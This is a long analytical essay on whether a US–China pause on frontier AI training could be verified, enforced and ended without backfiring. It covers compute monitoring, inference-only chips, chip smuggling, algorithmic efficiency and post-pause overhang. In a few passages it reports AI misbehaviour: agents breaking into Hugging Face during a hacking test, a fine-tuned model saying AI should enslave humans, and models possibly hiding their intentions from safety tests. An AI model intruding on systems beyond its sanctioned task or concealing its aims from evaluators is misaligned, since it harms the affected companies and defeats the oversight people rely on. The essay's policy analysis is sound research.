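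The satirical dialogue shows a misunderstanding that also occurs in real debates. PauseAI, an activist group, says it mainly wants an international treaty and that China must sign it. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. In the worked example, the opponent keeps citing the −3 that a state gets by pausing alone, while the supporter is proposing that both states pause and get 2 each.

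Alexander exaggerates when he has his supporter say that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause. The "surgical" pause in the 2023 debate he summarised was unilateral, and so is the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. Opponents may also have good reason to suspect that if China did not agree to a pause, campaigners would still push for one in the United States.

The opponent's best reply is that one country could sign a bilateral deal and secretly continue, leaving the other to pause alone without knowing it. An American who says "China will race ahead" may mean this. The concern deserves an answer, and promising that both countries will sign does not address it. Chinese officials would have every reason to suspect American intelligence agencies and military laboratories of secretly continuing too.

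The harm from such cheating would depend largely on how soon the honest side could respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader that is six months ahead of a follower. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader's work. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. On these assumptions, cheating could give the follower a dangerous temporary lead. But the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full three-year pause.

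Starting from prisoner's dilemma payoffs, Gan finds that monitoring can make a pause worthwhile for both countries if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Monitors don't have to catch every violation. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of catching the follower (the country that is behind) in time is enough to remove its incentive to cheat, because a country caught cheating gets only an ordinary race. Good monitoring makes cooperation possible, but both countries could still end up racing.

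The arrangement also gets harder to sustain over time. Both countries' stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, and after 24 months a cheat would need less than six months to catch up. Under Gan's illustrative figures, cooperation lasts only 18.9 months, about five months short of the two-year pause in the opening example. If both countries also carried out matching safety research that each could verify, it would last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would rule out a voluntary agreement from the start.

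## Whether violations could be detected and stopped

In Gan's model, a pause can hold if monitors have about a one-in-three chance of catching a violation in time. Whether real monitors could do that well depends on what they have to look for. Better AI comes from better algorithms, more data, skilled researchers and more compute. Detailed plans for a pause focus on compute because inspectors can track chips much more easily than ideas.

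### Why proposals target compute

Chips are much harder to copy or conceal than algorithms or trained models, at least in the quantities that matter. An algorithm can be sent by email, and a trained model is a file. *We need a hardware moratorium now* points out that once someone leaks a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can take them back. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. The site, in Texas, is larger than Central Park.

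The machines that make the chips are even harder to hide. Fithian and two Berkeley colleagues wrote in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that shipping each of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. *AI Breakout Time* adds that a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one, so a government that wants to control chips should start with the machines.

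Outsiders can already find the largest data centres. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 large sites in North America, Europe and Asia, with estimates of power and compute based partly on satellite images and permits. These estimates are useful but rough. In November, Epoch AI lowered its figure for Huawei's Horinger site from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. A 9 percent error would not hide a project the size of Astra, but the difference of 8,000 H100-equivalents is 500 times the largest cluster that the MIRI researchers would leave unmonitored.

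Company statements need to be checked against direct observation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found inconsistencies.

*We need a hardware moratorium now* is more pessimistic, arguing that data centres are easy to hide, unlike chip factories. This is too strong for a site that uses as much electricity as a city, but it is a reasonable worry about a site with a few hundred chips. Detection therefore depends heavily on how many chips a dangerous training run needs.

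### MIRI's cap on training

Scher and colleagues propose capping training at 10^24 operations, which is less than some models already in use required. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. Companies could still run existing models and train narrow ones, such as those that steer cars.

The plan allows up to 16 H100s to go unmonitored. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, someone with a legal cluster of that size could break the approval rule, which covers runs above 10^22 operations, in 18 days. Breaking the outright ban, which applies above 10^24 operations, would take about five years.

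An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement, and each country would also use its own intelligence services to check the other. Agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, compulsory reports, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, while engineers would try to build tamper-resistant devices that report from inside a chip whether it is training a model or running one.

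The limits on research are harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work they want to forbid, few enough for officials to interview. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only methods on an approved list. If a company used an unfamiliar method, that would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

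Members would respond to a government caught cheating with diplomatic pressure, then economic sanctions, and then whatever other means they chose to disrupt its project. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would first try to deny it chips and chipmaking equipment, then respond in the same way. These threats could probably restrain a small country, but it is hard to see who could coerce the United States or China, apart from each other.

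Monitoring known chips may also be less reliable than it sounds. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states could deceive the monitors, and that suspicion alone might ruin the arrangement. As a last resort, each side could switch its chips off and let the other's inspectors confirm that they have no power, which is much easier to check than what they are computing. But the owners would then lose the income from running existing models, so the pause would cost governments far more.

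The plan also leaves existing chips in place, so a country that withdrew could quickly begin a large training run. If members instead destroyed the chips and shut down the supply chain, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others plenty of time to react. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's models. They think strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter warning.

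### Plan A's open slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a less restrictive deal called Plan A, in a scenario presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan, they agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when models reach the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Before the pause, companies slowly build more capable models. Larsen, who supports the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

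During the pause, each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count the chips, and companies could train models only in audited data centres. Companies would also have to open their research to outsiders. Rodriguez and Cox explain in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that each country, rather than a world regulator, would regulate its own companies, and all the others could check the results.

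Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that owners could declare. Monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion. It would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site, which is little compared with the cost of an arms race.

The fraction of chips left untracked matters more than the price. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) puts the share of chips tracked at 98.5 percent. If the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s, missing 1 percent would leave 200,000 chips unmonitored, and missing 1.5 percent would leave 300,000. Either number would be enough for a large secret project if one government could gather most of the chips, but they would more likely belong to many owners in many countries.

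Plan A is meant to make such a project pointless. It calls for open research and widely available compute to bring many companies and countries close to the frontier. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the aim is to leave no state able to safely turn a large cluster into a sudden superintelligence project. Rodriguez and Cox add that a covert effort on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

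That argument works well while the open projects are advancing, but less well between 2035 and 2040, when they have stopped and a secret project only has to get past a fixed point. The growing stock of chips would also make cheating quicker each year, as in Gan's model, where a deal between equals survives only if a short lead isn't enough for one side to dominate the other. The penalty for a country caught cheating would be a return to the race, which is much simpler than sanctions and needs no vote.

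Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to the idea that monitoring can make the deal "trustless". Each government would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring devices and the inspectors, and trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. Some trust would remain, as he says, but the two governments would need far less of it than under an unmonitored promise, and they could check a declaration against satellite images and sales records. His other criticism is more damaging for anyone who wants to start soon. He says that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential systems do not yet exist.

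Openness about research can also weaken enforcement. One commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make the controls on data centres useless. The commenter wanted a legal ban on spreading such discoveries, with Chinese officials permanently inside American laboratories and American officials inside Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the algorithm, and each could secretly run it.

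One of the plan's writers accepted that tighter secrecy would have some benefits, but thought it would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Openness seems the better choice as long as a dangerous model needs an enormous data centre. But if a discovery removes that need, openness will have let every potential violator learn how to build one.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a pause of perhaps ten years that relies on manufacturers making inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Inference means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights by working backwards from each error. An inference-only chip restricts the operations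 needed for those adjustments, so even a very large number of these chips would not be practical for training a new frontier model.

Manufacturers could also make chips that run only approved models. Taalas, a Toronto company, has already built an extreme version, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. It permanently etched the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, into a chip. Taalas claims that the chip runs the model 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but independent testers had not published results when AI Central described it. The chip is good evidence that engineers can build such hardware, but weaker evidence that they can do so for frontier models, which are far larger. It also has some ordinary memory that can hold small add-ons, so its owner can still adjust the model a little.

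The few governments that host the key suppliers would police manufacturing. Owners would register their existing training-capable chips, and until the new chips replaced these, inspectors would check that nobody used them for frontier training. Scientists could keep some training-capable chips at internationally run sites for research they declare in advance. Fithian expects most owners to be easy to find, because a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment reports it to the tax authorities to claim a deduction.

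A country that openly defied the pause would lose access to machines, parts and materials from abroad. Fithian thinks this would slow a superpower considerably, but that imposing a pause on one would be much harder than getting it to agree. The plan therefore assumes that the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can confirm that the other has. He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. If so, a secret Chinese project to pass the frontier would need a large part of the country's chips, and their usual users would notice the loss.

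The plan is most vulnerable before the inference-only chips arrive in large numbers. Until then, it depends on a good count of existing chips and on the same inspections as the other two designs. Mint acknowledges that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete count.

Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centre team, said the company's models are essentially in constant training. In one common method, a model attempts a task many times and the developer then adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that worked. Inference-only chips could legally produce the attempts. A developer breaking the rules would still need training-capable chips to adjust the weights, but might need fewer of them.

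### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years under a fixed cap on training operations, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have taken 3^5, or 243, times as many operations at the start. If the yearly factor were six, the figure would be 7,776.

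To stay as strict as it was at the start, MIRI's ban would have to lower its training threshold from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. The plan now lets anyone train at that lower level without permission. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as fast, from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

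The next table applies the same arithmetic to Astra, assuming the original run used 100,000 chips and a cheat's run would take the same number of months. The last two rows show the results if a pause cuts the historical rate of progress by half and by nine-tenths, respectively (on a logarithmic scale).

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective training under a fixed cap after 5 years | Chips to repeat Astra after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
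|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 2,800 | 13 | Less than 1 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 11,000 | 410 | 2 |
| 1.73 times | 16 times | 33,000 | 6,400 | 410 |
| 1.12 times | 1.7 times | 80,000 | 58,000 | 33,000 |

The smallest numbers in the table are probably too low, since the trend is unlikely to continue until two chips can do the work of 100,000. But the trend is still a serious problem for the hardwired pause, which is meant to last ten years. At the historical rate, a cheat would need only a small room within five years. The professors partly concede this when they write that the pause could last a decade or more depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The two-year pause in the opening example would be much easier to enforce, because 11,000 chips still fill a data centre that inspectors could hope to find.

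The rate is uncertain because the threefold yearly decline is an average over a period that included some large jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 by itself, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments could prepare for a steady decline by lowering the cap on a schedule, but they might get no warning of a jump. A completely different way of building AI could need so little compute that it would fall under any cap.

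Supporters of a pause reply that it would slow the search for better algorithms. Researchers test their ideas by training models, so they could run fewer experiments under a pause, and some improvements help only at a scale that it would forbid. A reader in the *AI 2040* discussion estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. If a pause stopped all of that progress, the yearly gain would fall from 3 times to about 1.12 times, and after ten years a cheat would still need 33,000 chips to repeat Astra. The forecast for a long pause depends heavily on this one person's estimate.

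The designs also differ on algorithmic research. Scher and colleagues would forbid much of it. Plan A would slow it while letting data centres grow, which makes any surprise discovery more dangerous because so much hardware would be ready to use it. A contributor from Lightcone, a group that helped produce *AI 2040*, would instead strictly limit compute, which would slow research as a result. The contributor thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

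AI systems may weaken the reply. Scher and colleagues warn that a model able to do much of the work of AI research could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for limits on hardware. All three designs let people keep running existing models, at least for ordinary uses. A pause would therefore slow algorithmic progress less if it began after models had become good researchers, although the models would still need chips to test their ideas.

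*How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing AI agreements, responds to this problem. Its announcement, *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. This is a better way to think about a pause than asking whether governments can enforce one at all, because the table suggests that they might succeed for two years and fail in the sixth with the same inspectors and rules.

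### Smuggled chips and existing stocks

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether governments can keep track of chips, and the results so far are poor. *5G CATS* (2026) recounts that in August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged shipments continued for 33 months, from October 2022 to July 2025, which is longer than a two-year pause would last.

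On 1 October 2026, officers arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business in California. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China through the same two countries, with false papers about who would use them. Neither set of charges is proof of guilt. One estimate is that, in total, about $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached forbidden destinations in three months of 2025.

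Scher and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $31,000, so $1 billion would buy about 32,000 chips. The true number was probably lower, since smugglers charge extra and complete servers cost more than their chips alone. Even so, a government that collected a year's supply at that rate might have enough for a run like Astra's. There is no sign that any government has done this, and chips spread among many buyers are much less dangerous than the same number in one building.

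This evidence counts against the present controls more than against the three designs. Export controls apply when a company sells a chip, and nobody routinely checks where it goes afterwards. Investigators worked out the routes months or years later from shipping and payment records. Under a pause, inspectors could visit the registered owner and count the chips. China would also have agreed to help, whereas it now has no reason to stop imports that its companies want.

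The cases do weaken Fithian's point about tax records. Honest American businesses leave a long paper trail, but a smuggler's false papers are misleading. Chinese owners of smuggled chips might also hesitate to declare them, for fear of admitting a crime or losing the hardware. An amnesty for chips that arrived before the agreement could lead more owners to declare them.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments can't ignore old chips, even if new ones soon outnumber them, because what a secret project can do depends on how many unmonitored chips it has, not on their share of the world's total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since each superpower would assume the other was hiding some chips.

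Gaming hardware is another gap. The Earthmade indictment lists RTX 4090 and 5090 cards, which Nvidia sells to consumers, as well as its data centre chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer cards could be used to break an agreement. These cards are poorly suited to training frontier models today, but they would matter more each year if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate.

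### What could start now

The quickest way to check that a pause is being followed is to send inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and read-only access to internal messages and work logs. Hiding a frontier project from them would require many employees to lie consistently for months. Whole-Lab Inspection needs no new technology, but each government would have to let its rival's officials into companies that it regards as strategic assets. The inspectors also could not check a laboratory they did not know existed, so intelligence agencies would have to keep looking for secret ones.

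Rules can be simple at first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could begin with a temporary halt to training and require companies to use all their compute to run models for customers. Inspectors would not have to decide which training runs are safe, because any training run would be a violation. The group regards this as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume.

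Governments could also start almost immediately to count large data centres, register new chips and monitor ASML's sales. Location checks would be possible soon after. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had built software by December 2025 that could help show where its chips are. Finding chips that owners have already hidden would take longer, and nobody can be sure how long.

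Devices that let a rival confirm what a chip is doing, without revealing the owner's secrets, are still in development. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* gives a timeline of one to two years for the plan's verification technology. Chips that enforce the rules by themselves are further off. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that most proposals for these are still policy ideas rather than designs an engineer could build. Inference-only chips for frontier models would need design work and factory time, and replacing the existing stock would then take years of production.

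Waiting for the new devices could take up an entire two-year pause. The United States and China would do better to begin with inspectors and crude rules, and accept more intrusion and more idle chips than they want in the first months. A ten-year pause could not rely on those methods throughout, because a violation would require fewer and fewer chips, which would be harder to find. It would need the new devices, and probably limits on research too, within the first few years.

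## How an agreement in force could still fail

Suppose the United States and China sign the two-year pause from the opening example, and both largely obey it. The pause would then meet the standards of adoption and compliance. It could still fail on effect, if AI turns out no less dangerous than it would have been without the pause, or on exit, if the pause ends badly or never ends. Critics have described several ways this could happen. Some would be problems for almost any AI law, while others apply mainly to pauses that are very long or leave out important countries.

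### Rules that keep the wrong people busy

Regulators have to write rules about things they can check, which may not be the things that make a model dangerous. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), by the blogger 1a3orn, illustrates this with a short story. Alice, a safety researcher, has to get a new model past a federal agency. The model is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads, which breaks a fairness rule. Alice is far more worried about some abilities that nobody has properly explored, but Congress passed the rules before anyone invented the technique that worries her. She has spent two months investigating those abilities and a colleague one, but neither has found anything dangerous. Her manager tells her to work only on getting the agency's approval or lose her job.

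1a3orn points to a real parallel in institutional review boards, the committees that approve American research on human subjects. A programme in Michigan's intensive care units had sharply reduced infections by having doctors follow a five-step checklist. In 2007 a federal office halted the programme's data collection because it thought the programme needed a fuller review. The office relented a few months later.

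In another of the stories, an agency refuses a small group the compute for a harmless experiment on how models work internally. Big AI companies and defence contractors get their compute because the application forms suit their usual requests and they have known the officials for years. A pause that allowed approved safety experiments would need similar forms.

Regulators also face political pressure. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* assumes that within 10 to 20 years AI will threaten the incomes of well-connected professions such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that these groups will lobby its regulators. An agency that began by checking models for catastrophic risks could gradually take over decisions about how schools and clinics use them. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2024 that governments have little incentive to care about long-term, global harms and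 strong incentives to push AI forward for their own purposes.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) is a published conversation with antra, a contributor at the AI group Anima Labs. Even on optimistic assumptions, antra thought there was a 50 percent chance that the rules passed after an AI incident would be bad enough to damage alignment work permanently. But antra was also fairly sure that regulation would come anyway, so campaigners can only influence what it contains. If the alternative were no rules, those odds would be a good reason not to ask for any. The other participant, who had begun as a supporter of a pause, replied that lobbyists would do even more damage if nobody had a plan ready.

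Misdirection is a bigger problem for detailed rules than for a plain halt. A ban on all frontier training runs doesn't depend on tests of new models, such as how well they recognise tattooed faces. The problem returns once officials grant exceptions or decide which models are safe enough to build. *Pause For Thought* describes David Manheim's proposed regulator as similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. It would fast-track small models and trivial new uses of existing ones so that its staff could concentrate on the frontier. That would help if the agency could update its tests about as fast as the technology changes. Safety teams spending more hours on approvals than on experiments would be an early sign that the agency had fallen behind.

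### Work that moves elsewhere

A pause makes frontier training illegal, but many people will still want the results. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose expected illegal laboratories to rent computing power in countries outside the pause. She also expected the least cautious researchers to join companies in those countries, and governments there to encourage them in the hope of leaping ahead.

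1a3orn tells a similar story, in which a hit film about an AI that kills everyone frightens the United States into banning anyone from linking more than a handful of H100 chips. Researchers leave for India and Australia, which the United States cannot pressure because it needs their help against China. Within one to four years, frontier AI is back to where it was before the ban, but it is being developed in more countries and by less careful people.

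Both accounts describe a pause without China. If China took part, the work would more likely move to smaller countries, secret government projects or the armed forces. Neither superpower would readily show the other its military laboratories. A secret AI system is also more useful than a secret weapon of mass destruction because, as antra pointed out, a state has to reveal such a weapon to get much use out of it.

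A pause might encourage new projects. In antra's view, few people outside the leading companies look for better ways to build AI, because they expect those companies to find them first. If the leaders stop, a small group has more to gain from trying. *We're Not Ready*, a post on pausing and on companies' own safety policies, also warns about regulation with so many loopholes that it relies on developers to comply voluntarily. People who worry about the risks might then leave AI development altogether, while people who worry less race ahead.

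Outsiders can sometimes detect secret work from changes in researchers' behaviour. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn that they were probably building a bomb. During an AI pause, inspectors could ask why a group of well-known researchers had stopped publishing or moved to a country with a new data centre.

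How much displacement matters depends on how soon a hidden project could overtake the countries that have paused. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would take about four and a half. But the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the compute could take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years. A pause would probably also slow these efficiency gains.

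Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. He thinks even a few years would be well worth it, because the first years of extra alignment research would be the most valuable. A pause that eventually fails could therefore still achieve most of the good its supporters want.

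A made-up example shows when displacement would outweigh that benefit. Suppose the leading developers have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if they continue, and a 10 percent chance if they first pause to do more safety research. A less careful project that overtakes them during the pause has a 40 percent chance. If x is the probability of being overtaken, the risk with a pause is 0.4x + 0.1(1 − x), which is below 20 percent only when x is less than one third. A two-year pause by both the United States and China could plausibly keep x below one third. A ten-year pause by the United States alone almost certainly couldn't, because China is already close behind.

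One reader replied that Belrose had assumed, without argument, that international arms control was impossible. Manheim pressed her on how agreements fail. He said the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly worked, and the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, led to a huge change even though it was ineffective. He added that most treaties fall short of their aims, but he could think of few that had backfired.

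Manheim's point is a good reason not to treat every failed treaty as a disaster. The harm that Hoffman and colleagues found alongside the children's rights convention may be an exception, although the treaty did not necessarily cause it. But most treaties don't ask the leading countries to give up a lead in a valuable technology, so less can go wrong with them. The record of treaties in general is therefore only mildly reassuring about a pause that leaves out a serious competitor.

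### Safety research without new models

A pause is usually proposed to give alignment researchers more time. Belrose argued that they would waste much of it. In her view, they make progress by building a system, watching how it misbehaves and correcting it. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 quite well, so if a pause stopped researchers from testing their ideas on anything more capable, they would have little left to correct.

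Belrose's evidence was the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study then, and they mostly produced theory and toy experiments. She noted that MIRI, a leader in that work, had since admitted that its efforts failed. Progress came when companies had real language models to work on. One successful method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It made models better behaved and more useful, and she took this as a sign that a ban on improving AI's abilities would also block progress on safety.

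The years before 2020 are a loose comparison for a pause that starts now, because the field was tiny then and today's researchers would keep the models they already have. Research since Belrose wrote also gives her claim mixed support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o is not much more capable than GPT-4, so a cap near GPT-4's level would probably not have prevented the discovery. Later that year, Turner and colleagues produced the same effect in models small enough to run on a laptop.

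Other problems show up only in more capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes how the attack ended a period of optimism among researchers, although some commentators in the paper blame the artificial test more than the models' goals. GPT-4 could not have carried out such an attack, so nobody could have learned from one in 2023.

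Belrose was therefore right that some failures cannot be studied in advance, but her objection applies much more strongly to a cap at the 2023 level than to a pause that starts in 2027. The later pause would give researchers two years with models such as Astra, which almost nobody outside OpenAI has had long to examine. They would eventually learn less from each extra year with the same systems. If their papers increasingly proposed methods that could not be tested on any permitted model, that would be a sign that the pause had gone on too long to help this research.

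Whether a pause succeeds also depends on what researchers may do during it. Belrose feared that governments would require approval for safety experiments, in case the experiments also made AI more capable, and that this would slow safety research as drug regulation slows medical research. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. An agreement would then have to leave enough compute to run these systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would instead use the time to make humans more intelligent, so that the enhanced humans could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade, so a two-year pause would be too short for them.

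### A surge when the pause ends

During a pause on frontier training, manufacturers could still make better chips, companies could build better tools for existing models, and academics could save up ideas they were not yet allowed to try. When the pause ended, developers could use all of this at once. People who study AI call this stored-up potential an overhang. *We're Not Ready* warns that after a ban that covered only large training runs, progress could be much faster than it would otherwise have been, and the international race more intense.

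Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years. The table combines this hardware trend with the previous section's estimate of a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, slowed as before by half or by nine-tenths.

| Length of pause | Gain if algorithmic progress falls by half | Gain if it falls by nine-tenths |
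|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 times | 2 times |
| 5 years | 62 times | 7 times |
| 10 years | 3,900 times | 48 times |

A fivefold gain after a two-year pause would leave AI less advanced than if there had been no pause, since the same trends would have produced a gain of about 16 times over those two years. The fivefold gain would still be dangerous because developers could make about 14 months of normal progress all at once, with no time to study the systems in between. After a ten-year pause, the sudden gain would equal about six years of progress. The real gain could be larger, since the table leaves out any growth in the number of chips that companies own.

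An agreement could let developers use this gain gradually. If governments let effective training compute, which is adjusted for better algorithms, grow fourfold each year, developers would need about 14 months to use up the fivefold gain from a two-year pause. The reader who defended arms control agreed with Belrose that stopping and then removing every limit would make a sudden jump more likely, but added that nobody was proposing this.

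Belrose doubted that real governments would lift a pause carefully. Even if they lifted it gradually, the hardware available for training would improve faster than it would have without a pause. If countries outside the pause were catching up, politicians would also feel pressure to lift it quickly. She is probably right about a pause that ends because a rival is gaining. If both superpowers planned from the beginning how to end the pause, they would have more room to follow a schedule, especially if they also limited chip production. If companies were buying far more chips during the pause than their existing models needed, the governments would have good reason to expect a surge when it ended.

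*We're Not Ready* describes other ways a pause could end badly. Developers might find a new way to improve models that the law did not cover, or governments might accept safeguards that look better than they are. The public might also decide that supporters of the pause had raised a false alarm, because nothing terrible happened while it was in force. Supporters would find this hard to rebut, because a pause that worked could look exactly like one that was unnecessary.

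### A pause that never ends

A pause can also fail by lasting too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date, delaying its spread by more than ten years. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning, or set standards that almost nobody can meet. Building a nuclear power plant is legal in the United States, for example, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly changed since 1990.

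A temporary pause could also become permanent through repeated extensions. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy. It became part of a plan to phase out nuclear energy entirely, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. This is Barnett's best example, but Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so the moratorium returned the country to a policy that many voters had wanted for years. Other moratoriums have ended quickly, including the recombinant DNA pause, which Barnett also cites.

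An AI pause may be unusually hard to end if companies must first prove that their models are safe. No test can strictly prove this if a model might hide its intentions, and Barnett doubted that companies could meet such a standard even in decades. Officials who feared a surge in AI development after the pause would also have a reason to extend it, but a longer pause would make the eventual surge larger.

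Carlsmith offers a less demanding standard. Delay also does harm, because people die and humanity faces other threats while it waits for the benefits that safe AI might bring. He puts the average person's annual risk of death at about 0.75 percent and the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year of pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than these amounts.

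Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and each year of research removes a quarter of what is left. The first year lowers it by 5 percentage points and the second by 3.75. Someone who considers only people alive today and uses the 0.75 percent figure would end the pause after seven years, with a 2.7 percent risk remaining. Someone who considers only humanity's long-term survival and uses 0.1 percent would wait fourteen years, until the risk was below 0.4 percent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses 2.5 percent for the yearly risk of death, which would end the pause after three years, when the risk from AI would still be about 8.4 percent. None of them would wait for proof that AI was safe, but even people who agree about the danger can disagree by years about when to restart.

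Somebody also has to decide whether a new model is safe enough. Within one country, a company could show its evidence to a regulator that does not build AI. Carlsmith sees a serious difficulty between rival countries. If the United States had to show an international body how its next model worked, it would assume that some of the staff would pass the secrets to China, which might then use them in a hidden project. The two governments could share everything, but the leader would lose its advantage in algorithms. Or they could refuse to approve anything, but then the pause would have no way to end. He mentions AI-assisted verification as a possible middle way, but the two-year pause would need a workable procedure before its last few months.

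Enforcing a very long pause could itself be harmful. Barnett estimated in 2023 that 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's plan would allow in a training run, cost only about $1 million and might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. Once many people could afford dangerous training, inspectors would have to watch people as well as data centres. He compared the problem to tax havens, which survive because any country can profit by refusing to cooperate, and concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades might require a global police state. Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if a global pause worked.

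Another participant in the debate replied that people and governments would drop the pause before they accepted such a regime. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. That is good evidence that oppressive governments are common, but much weaker evidence that rival states would create one together to control computers. The fear is also hard to apply to a two-year pause with inspectors at large data centres. It is more serious for a pause of several decades, particularly if one country or alliance enforces it through military dominance.

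Carlsmith shares the worry about concentrated power, though he notes that unrestrained AI development could concentrate power too. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses, which end an agreement on a set date unless its members renew it. If members kept renewing a pause without saying what would allow them to lift it, that would be a clear warning sign that it had become permanent.

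### Objections that cannot all come true

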